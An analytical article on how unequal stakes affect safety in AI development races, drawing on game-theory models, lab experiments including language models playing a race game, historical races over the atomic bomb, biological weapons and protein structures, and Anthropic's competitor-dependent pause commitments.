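A side therefore prefers deploying to being beaten whenever V is at least I/s. With I = 1 and s = 0.5, the threshold is 2, however large D is. If waiting kept a side safe from the disaster, D would count against deploying, and with D = 5 the threshold would be 7.

When V is between 2 and 7, each side prefers deploying to letting the rival deploy, but expects a net loss from doing so. Tan calls this range the suicide region. At V = 4, for example, deploying is worth −1.5, while letting the rival deploy is worth −2.5. If D rises from 5 to 10, the top of the range rises from 7 to 12 and the bottom stays at 2.

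The cancellation depends on both sides being equally likely to cause a disaster. Tan also considers a side that believes its own safety work is better than its rival's. It then has a further motive to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. If it thinks its own safety level is s and its rival's is r, deploying first is worth an additional D(s − r), and the threshold falls to

(I − D(s − r))/s.

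With I = 1, D = 5, s = 0.5 and r = 0.4, the threshold falls from 2 to 1. If D is 10, the threshold falls to 0, so the side would deploy even if the AI were worth nothing to it. Greater fear of a disaster therefore makes the side want to deploy sooner. Tan quotes leaders of several AI companies who justify their own speed by saying their rivals would be less careful.

The belief that a rival is less careful is about safety, not the prize. A side can doubt that AI will bring much power or profit and still rush to deploy because it distrusts its rival's engineers. Both sides can hold this belief at once, although at most one can be right. A race can therefore be dangerous even when neither side expects much from winning, if each thinks the other is less careful.

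### Moving just before the doubting side would

A convinced side prefers deploying to being beaten once its safety level reaches the threshold I/s, which is 0.1 when V = 10 and I = 1. But it can keep improving its system past that point as long as its rival is also waiting. It only has to deploy just before the doubting side would.

Suppose the doubting side's V is 2. Until the safety level reaches 0.5, it would rather let its rival win than deploy its own system. The convinced side can therefore wait until just before that point. If D = 5, waiting raises the convinced side's expected payoff from −4.5 to 1.5. The table gives the results for several pairs of beliefs, assuming safety research follows Tan's formula and takes a year to reach a safety level of 0.5.

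| The two sides' values of V | Time before deployment | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 12 months | 50% |
| 10 and 2 | 12 months | 50% |
| 6 and 6 | 3 months | 83% |
| 10 and 10 | 2 months | 90% |

Here the doubting side's belief determines the risk, the reverse of Polborn's result. The risk is 90% when both sides are convinced and 50% when at least one side doubts. If the doubting side thinks the prize is worth less than the cost of deploying, it never deploys, so the convinced side can wait as long as it likes.

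The difference arises because the doubting side in Polborn's model can match a looser system without adding to the danger, whereas in Tan's model it must bear a cost, I, to deploy first. A side that hardly wants the prize won't accept that cost for a system that will probably fail.

The saviour premium can use up much of the extra time. Suppose the doubting side still values the prize at 2 but believes its rival's safety level is always 0.1 below its own. With D = 5, it would deploy once its safety level reached 0.25, after about five months. The convinced side would have to deploy before then. If the two sides are in fact equally careful, the chance of disaster is 75% instead of 50%.

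The convinced side also has to know how much its rival wants the prize. If it fears that the doubting side secretly values winning at 5, it can't risk waiting beyond a safety level of 0.2. It would then deploy after about four months with an 80% chance of disaster, even if the rival would have waited a year.

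## When the convinced side is behind

A convinced side that is ahead can often be careful and still win, but one that is behind may have no chance of winning unless it takes risks. In the basic model with public capabilities, a keen laggard already forces the leader to give up safety, but the laggard never runs its own system because the leader always stays just out of reach. Stafford and colleagues study what happens when the laggard can act.

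### A laggard that can gamble

In the model, two states learn about a technology over a series of rounds. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every round it has the same small chance of moving up a level. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and wins without any danger. Before reaching level 3, a state can wait or use what it has. A state at level 2 can also use a weaker version that it understands better, which is safer but less likely to win.

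Winning is worth 0 to a state, losing −e, and a disaster −1. Adding 1 to each number gives the payoffs of the basic model, so e has the same meaning as before. Stafford and colleagues describe rivals with a high e as highly adversarial, but they point out that e equally measures how desperate the rivals are to win, which depends on the prize gap.

Suppose the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1, and each has a 1% chance per round of moving up. The table shows the possible results of trying to use the technology in one round. The figures follow one of the paper's examples, using a single value from the range it gives for the laggard's ability.

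| Who tries what | Wins | Causes a disaster | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard, its only version | 3% | 11% | 86% |
| Leader, weaker version | 13% | 1% | 86% |
| Leader, most powerful version | 14% | 11% | 75% |

The laggard's attempt is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win, but the laggard will still make it if losing is bad enough. If it is sure to lose by waiting, its expected payoff from waiting is −e. An attempt settles the race 14% of the time, and 11/14 of those cases (79%) are disasters. The laggard therefore gambles if its e is above about 0.79. The full model, which also allows for the chance of catching up, gives almost the same threshold.

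The threshold also depends on the laggard's capability. If its attempt won only 1% of the time, with the same 11% chance of disaster, its e would need to exceed about 0.94 for it to gamble. Stafford and colleagues conclude that a laggard gambles if it is both highly adversarial and close to the leader, and waits until it catches up if it is only moderately adversarial or not very capable.

They express this with the product of e and the chance that the laggard's technology settles the race in one round, for better or worse. In the example, that chance is 0.14, and the product divides races between equally keen rivals into three ranges:

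- Up to 0.02 (an e of up to 0.14), both states wait until one of them masters the technology, and there is no disaster.
- Between 0.02 and about 0.11 (an e of up to 0.79), the laggard waits, and the race becomes slightly more dangerous if it catches up.
- Above about 0.11, the laggard gambles, and the race becomes safer if it catches up.

The lower boundary is twice the danger of the weaker version. When two states are level at 2 and both wait, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects −e/2. The weaker version has a 14% chance of sparing a state that expected loss and a 1% chance of causing a disaster, so using it is worthwhile if 0.14 × e/2 is more than 0.01. Stafford and colleagues prove that an upper boundary exists under certain conditions. The value of 0.11 comes from solving this example.

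### Which side is convinced matters more than how many are

Stafford and colleagues give both states the same e. The next table is a new calculation that solves the example with different values.

| Leader's e | Laggard's e | What the laggard does | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Waits | 7% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Waits | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Gambles | 41% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Gambles | 41% |

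The leader uses the weaker version in every row. The two middle rows contain the same pair of beliefs, but the race is about six times as dangerous when the convinced side is behind. Gambling raises the laggard's chance of winning only from 3% to 11%. If the laggard reached level 2 before anyone acted, it could use the weaker version too, and the chance of disaster would be 7%.

For this reason, Stafford and colleagues suggest that other countries might make a race safer by helping a desperate laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They warn against reading this as general advice, because reducing the enmity between the rivals may work better. Helping a very weak laggard could also make it just capable enough to gamble.

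### How the leader responds

A laggard's gamble can make the leader hurry as well. In another of the paper's examples, the leader's weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster in a round, and its most powerful version has a 15% chance. If the laggard waits, using the weaker version cuts the danger by two thirds. But if the laggard is about to make an attempt that also carries a 15% risk, the leader faces about a 15% chance of disaster with the weaker version and 16% with the powerful one. The powerful version also wins 80% of the time, compared with 34% for the weaker one. Since holding back barely reduces the danger, the leader tries to finish before the laggard can act.

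This motive disappears if a disaster harms only the state that causes it. Stafford and colleagues find that their main results still hold in that case, because each state still wants to win.

A leader that hardly cares who wins may either wait or act at once, depending on what it expects the laggard to do. In the first example, suppose the leader's e is 0.1 and the laggard's is 0.9. If the leader waits, the laggard has about an even chance of catching up before the leader finishes, so the laggard waits too, and the chance of disaster is only 3%. But if the leader expects the laggard to gamble, it acts at once, because holding back would leave a 70% chance of disaster. The laggard then gambles because it has little hope of catching up, and the chance of disaster is 41%. Both outcomes are equilibria. A doubting leader can therefore keep a convinced laggard from gambling by waiting, but only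 if the laggard trusts it to go on waiting. The safer outcome also depends on the assumption that the laggard learns as fast as the leader.

Safety research can lower or raise the chance of disaster, depending on e. In the second example, suppose researchers cut the danger of the most powerful version from 22% to 15%. If both states have an e of 0.6, they were already willing to use that version, and the overall chance of disaster falls from 24% to 16%. If both have an e of 0.3, they were holding back but now become willing to use it, and the chance rises from 4% to 16%. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation.

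### What people did in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han provide the most direct evidence on whether people take more risks when they fall behind in an AI race. Pairs of participants recruited online played rival companies. In each round, a Safe choice moved a company forward one step and an Unsafe choice moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round. The company in front at the end won 100 units, or the two shared the prize if they were tied.

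Only a winner or a player tied for first could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. A player who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 27 each in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

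The results supported neither of the preregistered hypotheses. In the main sample of 338 people, participants in both the 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time after the first round. Their willingness to accept risk in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices either. The 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing how the other two behaved, chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

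The link with falling behind comes from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions. The table shows how the estimates change with the statistical model. A positive number means Unsafe was more likely, and the p-value is the chance of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no real effect.

| Statistical model | Rival chose Unsafe last time | Player is one step further ahead |
|---|---|---|
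| Each factor separately | 0.863 (p < 0.001) | 0.106 (p < 0.1) |
| With interactions | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) |
| With interactions and first choice | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| Preregistered type of model | 0.282 (p = 0.057) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

For a player at the average position who had just chosen Safe, the estimate of 0.607 means that a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8. The last model allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, and this roughly halves the estimate, so part of the apparent response to the rival may reflect differences between pairs.

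The evidence on race position is weaker. The sign changes between the first and second rows, and only one of the negative estimates is significant at the 5% level. That estimate applies only when both players had just chosen Safe, when being a step further ahead lowered the odds of Unsafe by 26%. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe, the summed coefficients imply that being a step further ahead raised those odds by 19% if the rival had chosen Safe and by 23% if the rival had also chosen Unsafe. The data are consistent with careful players starting to take risks when they fall behind, but they don't show that players who are behind generally take more risks.

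Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, calculate from the same data that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. The rules guarantee a difference in this direction, because both players complete the same number of rounds and the one who chooses Unsafe more often always finishes ahead. For the same reason, a player who is behind has chosen Unsafe less often so far, which makes it hard to separate the effect of position from the player's general habits.

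Both players competed for the same prize, so the experiment does not test what happens when one wants to win more than the other. The risk was also private, so players who expected to lose had no setback to fear and still earned more in each round by choosing Unsafe. In Stafford and colleagues' model, by contrast, a laggard that gambles risks a disaster that would be worse for it than losing.

### Language models in the same race

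Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time. People differed widely from one another, while most of the models kept to a few patterns of play.

Pham and colleagues examined race position in games with three to five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was in front or tied for first and 33% when it was last. But when its instructions described its company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time in front and 50% in last place. The researchers think this reversal probably happens because players who often choose Unsafe move to the front. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in any position.

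A model may also lose track of who is ahead. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model not among the seven. It recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. These results are therefore poor evidence about how companies or governments would respond to falling behind.

### Risk-taking in other tournaments

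Evidence from other kinds of competition is mixed. *Optimal Risk Taking in an Uneven Tournament Game with Risk Averse Players* (Kräkel, 2007) cites studies in which fund managers who were likely to lose took more risk than likely winners, and a study that found a similar pattern among professional football teams that were behind. It also cites a study of stock-car racing in which drivers took more risk when the prizes and the differences between them were large. That result bears more on the effect of a larger prize gap than on the effect of rank.

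Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, gave two players a choice between a safe and a risky strategy. Their theory predicts that the choice depends on the size of the lead and on how strongly the outcomes of the players' gambles are correlated, and participants mostly behaved as predicted. The correlation matters because a leader can protect its lead by copying the laggard's gamble, and copying protects it better when the two gambles would succeed or fail together than when they are independent.

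However, *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* (Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach, 2017), a study of professional teams, found no support for the prediction that teams with nothing to lose take more risks in the final stage.

Kräkel's own model has a different problem, which is that the side that gambles is the one that wants the prize less. Two players first choose how much luck will affect the result and then how much effort to make. Because of the discouragement effect, the player with less to gain is likely to lose. If there is no limit on luck, this player wants the result to depend on luck alone, since that gives it an even chance of winning without any effort.

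If the role of luck is limited, both players may prefer as little luck as possible. In one of Kräkel's examples, the keener player always prefers this if its gain from winning is more than about 2.7 times its rival's. The rival may prefer it too, because more luck would make the result less certain and lead both players to put in more effort.

Risk in this model means only that the result is unpredictable, and no disaster can harm both players. If failure could destroy what a doubting side already has, that side would have less reason to gamble. Still, the model shows why the cause of a side's lag matters, since a side that started late may be desperate to win, but one that fell behind through lack of interest probably isn't.

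### An experiment with two separate prizes

None of these experiments combined unequal prizes with a disaster that harms both players. A modified version of Fernández Domingos and Han's game could do so. Each player would start with 100 units, and both would lose them in a disaster. If there was no disaster, both would keep their units and the winner would also gain a prize. A player's e would be its prize divided by the prize plus 100, so prizes of 25, 100 and 400 would give values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

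Three other rules would have to change. The chance of disaster would depend on how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, but both players would bear the loss. There would be no payments for each round, so the only benefit of choosing Unsafe would be speed. The computer would also give one player at random a head start and add some luck to each player's progress. Players' habits would then not affect who started behind, and the less careful player would not always win.

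Both players would see both prizes. Five groups would be enough for the main comparisons:

| Leader's prize | Laggard's prize | Average e |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 25 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 400 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.8 |

The three groups with an average e of 0.5 would test whether unequal prizes alone change the risk, and whether it matters which player has the larger prize. Stafford and colleagues' model suggests that disasters would be more common when the laggard has the larger prize. Leaders with a prize of 400 would face a rival with little to gain in one group and a rival with as much to gain as they have in another. If they chose Unsafe just as often in both, that would count against the idea that a convinced side slows down when its rival loses interest.

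Choices in the 2026 experiment varied so much between people that this last comparison would need about 90 pairs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points. With five groups, that comes to 900 participants.

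## Past races in which the rivals' stakes differed

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence about rivals with unequal stakes comes from past races. A rival's loss of interest can slow the other side only if that side learns of it, believes it and has no other reason to hurry. These conditions held to different degrees in the races to build the atomic bomb, develop biological weapons and publish protein structures.

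### The atomic bomb

Germany began its wartime uranium research in September 1939, almost three years before the United States formally set up the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) describes why the German effort stayed small. In December 1941, as the war in Russia went badly, Germany ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the war. The army then decided to hand the uranium work back to a state research council. In June 1942, the munitions minister, Albert Speer, became convinced that developing an atomic bomb was futile and started the V-2 rocket programme instead. The rockets cost about 2 billion marks, while the estimated wartime budget for nuclear research was 10 million.

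Historians disagree about how much of a bomb programme Germany gave up. Popp and colleagues argue that it never started one. The army's report of February 1942 praised plutonium as a possible explosive, but its technical chapters showed no work on it, even though American physicists had published the finding that pointed to it 20 months earlier. The historian Mark Walker holds that German scientists worked as hard as they could with the materials they had. Both sides agree that the German state never made the industrial effort a bomb required.

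German intelligence apparently had no idea how large the American project was, so this was not a discouragement effect. German officials did not think a bomb would be useless, but in 1940 a quick victory over France had made one seem unnecessary, and by 1942 it seemed that building one would take too long to affect the war.

American officials took more than two years to be sure that Germany was not building a bomb. In Britain, the physicist Rudolf Peierls studied German scientific journals in the first years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. But in August 1943, the committee that set policy for the Manhattan Project warned that Germany might finish first if the war dragged on. In March 1944, Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of Los Alamos, told a security officer about a new German paper. It suggested that the Germans were far behind, but he cautioned that it might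 be a deception.

In November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos seized German papers in Strasbourg that provided the decisive evidence about Germany's atomic program. According to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, later called the papers irrefutable proof that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind in reactor research. Houghton's dissertation on scientific intelligence also dates the discovery to 1944.

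Ignorance of Germany's decision could therefore explain American haste for about 29 months, from June 1942 to November 1944, but not for the eight months after that, up to the first atomic test in July 1945.

### Whether the Americans slowed down

Makhijani (1995), in *“Always” the target?*, concludes that the Alsos finding made no difference to the project. The spending plans of its commander, General Leslie Groves, support this. On 23 April 1945, Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, wrote that there no longer appeared to be any possibility of a German atomic bomb in the war. The same document contains these figures, in millions of dollars:

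| Period | Construction | Operations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to March 1945 | 1,148 | 345 | 1,493 |
| April to June 1945 (planned) | 317 | 140 | 457 |
| July 1945 to June 1946 (planned) | 195 | 697 | 892 |

Construction spending was due to fall because the plants were nearly finished, while operating spending was due to rise from about $47 million a month to $58 million. Groves expected large savings only if the whole war ended early. The workforce had peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, but many of those workers were builders, so its later decline is not a sign that the project had slowed.

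There is less evidence about precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to allow time for more calculations and tests. The scientists showed that ignition was improbable, but some worried until after the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues partly attribute the preference for speed to uncertainty about Germany's progress. That uncertainty was gone by the time of the test, yet Groves proposed no extra time for safety research in his memorandum, and the only precautions he described were the safety distances around the plants. One memorandum can't show what the scientists did day to day, but it gives no sign that officials took more care because Germany was out of the race.

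### Reasons to continue without Germany

Some reasons for continuing predated the news from Strasbourg. In May 1943, the policy committee discussed where to use the first bomb and favoured a Japanese fleet in the Pacific, because its members thought the Germans would be more likely than the Japanese to learn something from a bomb that failed to explode. Groves later wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Makhijani calls the evidence for this early choice fragmentary, but it suggests that officials wanted the bomb for more than deterring Germany.

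Many scientists thought they were racing Germany. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Makhijani in 1995 that he was amazed to learn of the 1943 discussion, because until Germany surrendered he had believed it was the first target. Joseph Rotblat left the project in December 1944 once he knew that Germany was no longer a nuclear threat, but he was not allowed to discuss his reasons with his colleagues. Most of them stayed, and Rotblat later suggested that one reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work.

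Other motives grew as the project did. In March 1945, James Byrnes, who directed the mobilisation of the war economy, warned President Roosevelt that failure would bring relentless investigation and criticism. The more the government spent, the more it needed a result to justify the cost. *Who Approved the Trinity Test* (Anders, 1988) describes the project's "tremendous bureaucratic momentum by late 1944". Groves also wanted the United States to keep its lead in atomic energy after the war. He knew that the Soviet Union, which was about to replace Germany as the rival, had been trying to obtain the project's secrets since early 1943.

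The Americans' steady pace after November 1944 counts against the claim that a leader slows down once its rival gives up. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that a leader slows down when beating that rival was its only reason to hurry, because the Americans still had a war to finish and a future competitor to think about. In *Racing to Ruin*, even a lone developer continues as long as further progress is worth the risk.

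The timing also makes this a poor test. When the news arrived, the United States had paid for most of its plants and was months from a working bomb, so stopping would have meant giving up a great deal for little savings. The test would have been better if Americans had learned in mid-1942, before they started on the large plants, that Germany wasn't building a bomb. Albert Einstein, who had alerted Roosevelt in 1939 that atomic bombs might be possible, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail. That suggests earlier news might have mattered, although Einstein did not control the project.

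A country that doesn't know its rival has left the race may also attack that rival. In February 1943, Allied-trained saboteurs blew up equipment at a Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water for its reactor experiments. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, Germany had already judged at the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed.

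### Biological weapons

The United States publicly left the biological arms race in November 1969, when President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks. The country had a large nuclear arsenal, so biological weapons added little to its power. In 1972, it joined the Soviet Union and other states in signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention bans developing and stockpiling such weapons but provides no inspectors to check that states comply. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

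At least some Soviet officials did not believe the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had dismissed Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans were hiding their work more carefully. Alibek changed his mind only after visiting former American weapons sites in December 1991. Emery-Xu and colleagues also report that Soviet biologists cited the Americans' potential to catch up as a reason to put performance ahead of safety.

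In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson and colleagues later showed in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 died.

The Sverdlovsk release shows how dangerous the programme was, but it is weaker evidence that racing caused the danger, because laboratory accidents also happen without a race. The release harmed the developer's own side and not its rival. That kind of risk should make a developer more careful, at least if the people who set the pace are among those at risk, but the victims in Sverdlovsk were mostly local residents and workers.

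Soviet behaviour could reflect distrust, a strong belief in the weapons' value, or both. A government that competes only because it thinks its rival is cheating should stop once it has convincing proof that the rival has quit. A government that believes strongly in the weapons' value would continue anyway, and might see an advantage in being the only one to have them. Alibek's account supports the distrust explanation. The size of the programme, and the decision to break a treaty the Soviet Union had just signed, suggest that its leaders also valued the weapons highly. The two motives can reinforce each other, because officials who want a secret programme have a reason to believe that their rival has one.

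The records would be evidence against the claim that a rival's exit slows the other side only if they showed that Soviet leaders expanded their programme even though they knew the Americans had stopped. Alibek's account suggests otherwise, but he was one official recalling what he and his colleagues had believed, and he did not set national policy. Clear proof in the 1970s that the Americans had stopped might or might not have changed the leaders' minds.

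The prize was also changing. Genetic engineering emerged in the early 1970s, just as the United States left the race, and made new kinds of biological weapons seem possible. The Soviet Union might therefore have expanded its programme even if it had trusted the Americans. Secrecy makes it even harder to separate the effect of distrust from that of the new technology, since neither government could easily see what the other was doing.

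### The race to publish protein structures

Scientific races offer much better data, though rushing does less harm in them. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which help researchers explain diseases and design drugs. Two teams often study the same protein without knowing how far the other has got. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examines how this competition affects the quality of their work.

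In their model, a scientist decides how long to work on a project before publishing. More time improves quality but raises the risk that a rival will publish first. If m is the time spent, the scientist chooses it to maximise

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂].

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and r is the discount rate. P is the project's potential, Q(m) is its quality, and π is the chance of finishing first. The shares of credit for first and second place are θ₁ and θ₂.

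P multiplies the whole expression, so raising both sides' payoffs in the same proportion has no direct effect on the best choice, as in the basic model. Important projects are rushed because they attract more competition. A scientist who thinks a rival is probably working on the same protein has more to lose by waiting.

Hill and Stein test this with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which scientists around the world submit their structures. They study 20,434 newly solved proteins, using four measures:

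- **Potential** is the predicted citation rank of the resulting paper over three years. The prediction uses only facts that scientists could know beforehand, such as the organism the protein comes from and the number of earlier papers about it. It accounts for about 18% of the variation in actual ranks.
- **Competition** means that a second team had already submitted its own structure when the first team's became public. This happened for about 8% of the proteins that ordinary university and company laboratories solved.
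- **Speed** is the time between collecting the X-ray data and submitting the structure. It leaves out the often slow work of growing protein crystals.
- **Quality** combines three technical measures of how detailed the data are and how well the proposed structure fits them. The archive calculates or checks these itself, so scientists can't inflate them.

For ordinary laboratories, Hill and Stein compare proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, an increase of more than 60%. Laboratories finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower. Larger proteins are harder to work on, but adjusting for size reduced the quality difference by only about a tenth. A smaller difference remained when Hill and Stein compared projects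 by the same lead scientist, so the result does not come only from careless scientists choosing high-potential proteins.

### Scientists with less to gain from being first

About a fifth of the protein structures came from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose task is to solve a wide variety of proteins and share the results. They publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for ordinary laboratories, so being first matters less to them. These groups and ordinary laboratories are the closest measured case of rivals who value the same prize differently.

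The table applies Hill and Stein's estimates to the same comparison of high-potential and low-potential proteins.

| Change from low to high potential | Ordinary laboratories | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 2.5 months less | 1.8 months more | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

Both kinds of team produced work of similar quality on proteins with little potential. As potential rose, ordinary laboratories sped up, while structural-genomics groups took more time. Quality fell for both, but by much less in the structural-genomics groups. Hill and Stein suggest that quality may have fallen in these groups because important proteins are harder to solve in ways their data don't capture, or because the groups still care a little about being first. They prefer to attribute only the difference between the two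 declines, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition, and regard it as a cautious estimate.

If both kinds of team had shown the same pattern, hard proteins would have been a likelier cause of the lower quality than competition. The results therefore support the idea that a side with less to gain from winning cuts fewer corners. They don't show whether a laboratory with more to gain slows down when its rival has less to gain. Testing that would require knowing who each laboratory thought it was racing against, and structural biologists usually keep their projects secret.

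Structural-genomics teams are also larger, listing about eight authors per structure compared with fewer than five in ordinary laboratories, and they tend to study smaller and simpler proteins. They finish more than a year sooner on average, largely because they seldom write a paper. Comparing low-potential with high-potential proteins removes any difference between the groups that is the same for both kinds, but it can't rule out that larger teams cope better with important proteins for reasons unrelated to the prize.

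### What scientists expect to do without a rival

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that comes closer to testing the effect of removing a rival. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Some read that another team was almost certainly working on something very similar, and others read that this was very unlikely. The first group expected to submit a paper in 11 months, and the second in 17 months.

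The scientists' planned precautions changed much less. Hill and Stein asked about six checks, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing the analysis. A probable rival lowered the combined score for these checks by 3.4%, and the scores for checks involving new or repeated experiments by 5% to 10%. A rival's exit might therefore give scientists much more time without a matching increase in care, although they could also use the extra time to do each check more thoroughly.

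The two groups' answers about speed differed in the same way in every field Hill and Stein surveyed, with 8,237 responses in total, which gives some support to the claim that a rival's exit slows the other side. But these are answers about imaginary projects, and fewer than one in ten of the scientists they contacted replied. The question also described a rival that was probably absent from the start, while a laboratory whose rival drops out later may already have made plans it doesn't want to change. The experimental contests discussed earlier, in which participants risked real money, gave much weaker evidence that the keener side eases off.

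The prize gap in this field is also fairly small. In a separate study of the same archive, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that teams beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations than the winners and were less likely to publish in top journals. The second team still gets most of the credit. Laboratories rush anyway, which suggests that a race can affect quality without an enormous prize gap.

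Other scientists can also repair rushed work in this field. Later versions of the same structures recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, although the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. Scientists may accept lower quality more readily when they know that someone can correct it, so the size of these effects doesn't carry over to a technology whose first failure could be permanent.

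In the early days of structural biology, a team that had grown crystals of a protein would announce it, often in a paper, and other scientists usually left that protein alone. The team could then work out the structure without fear of losing the race. This custom disappeared as more scientists entered the field and fewer unsolved proteins remained. Comparing the quality of structures before and after is therefore a weak test of whether a rival's exit leads to more careful work, because the competition and the proteins being studied were changing at the same time.

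## What AI developers and governments do about slowing down

Some AI developers have said in writing when they would slow down, and several of these promises depend on what their rivals do. These promises show how each company expects to behave if it gets ahead or if a competitor is less careful.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its first safety policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards.

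Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The table shortens the wording in force since 8 July 2026, which comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

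| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it can |
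| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic considers a model highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers this threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, probably because AI is doing the research, with further acceleration likely to follow.

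The promise in the first row resembles the leader's behaviour in the basic model, where a leader that is far enough ahead can be completely safe and still win. But the promise depends on how capable the competitors are, not on how much they want the prize. Under this clause, a competitor with an equally good model would keep Anthropic from slowing down even if it was sceptical about the prize, while one that was years behind would not, even if it was firmly convinced of the prize's value.

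Neither promise to delay applies if one capable competitor is careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and can't say that all its competitors have strong safeguards. It explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is close to Polborn's model, in which the least restricted system determines the risk for everyone. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

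The first promise also requires clear evidence about systems that competitors may be keeping secret. Anthropic admits that it often won't know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement. If it can't tell how close its competitors are, the promise doesn't oblige it to slow down. Similarly, uncertainty about Germany's progress gave the Manhattan Project a reason to hurry.

Anthropic can also change the terms of its policy, although its board must approve each change and the company must publish it. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. In the July version, it clarified that a steady overall pace of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools.

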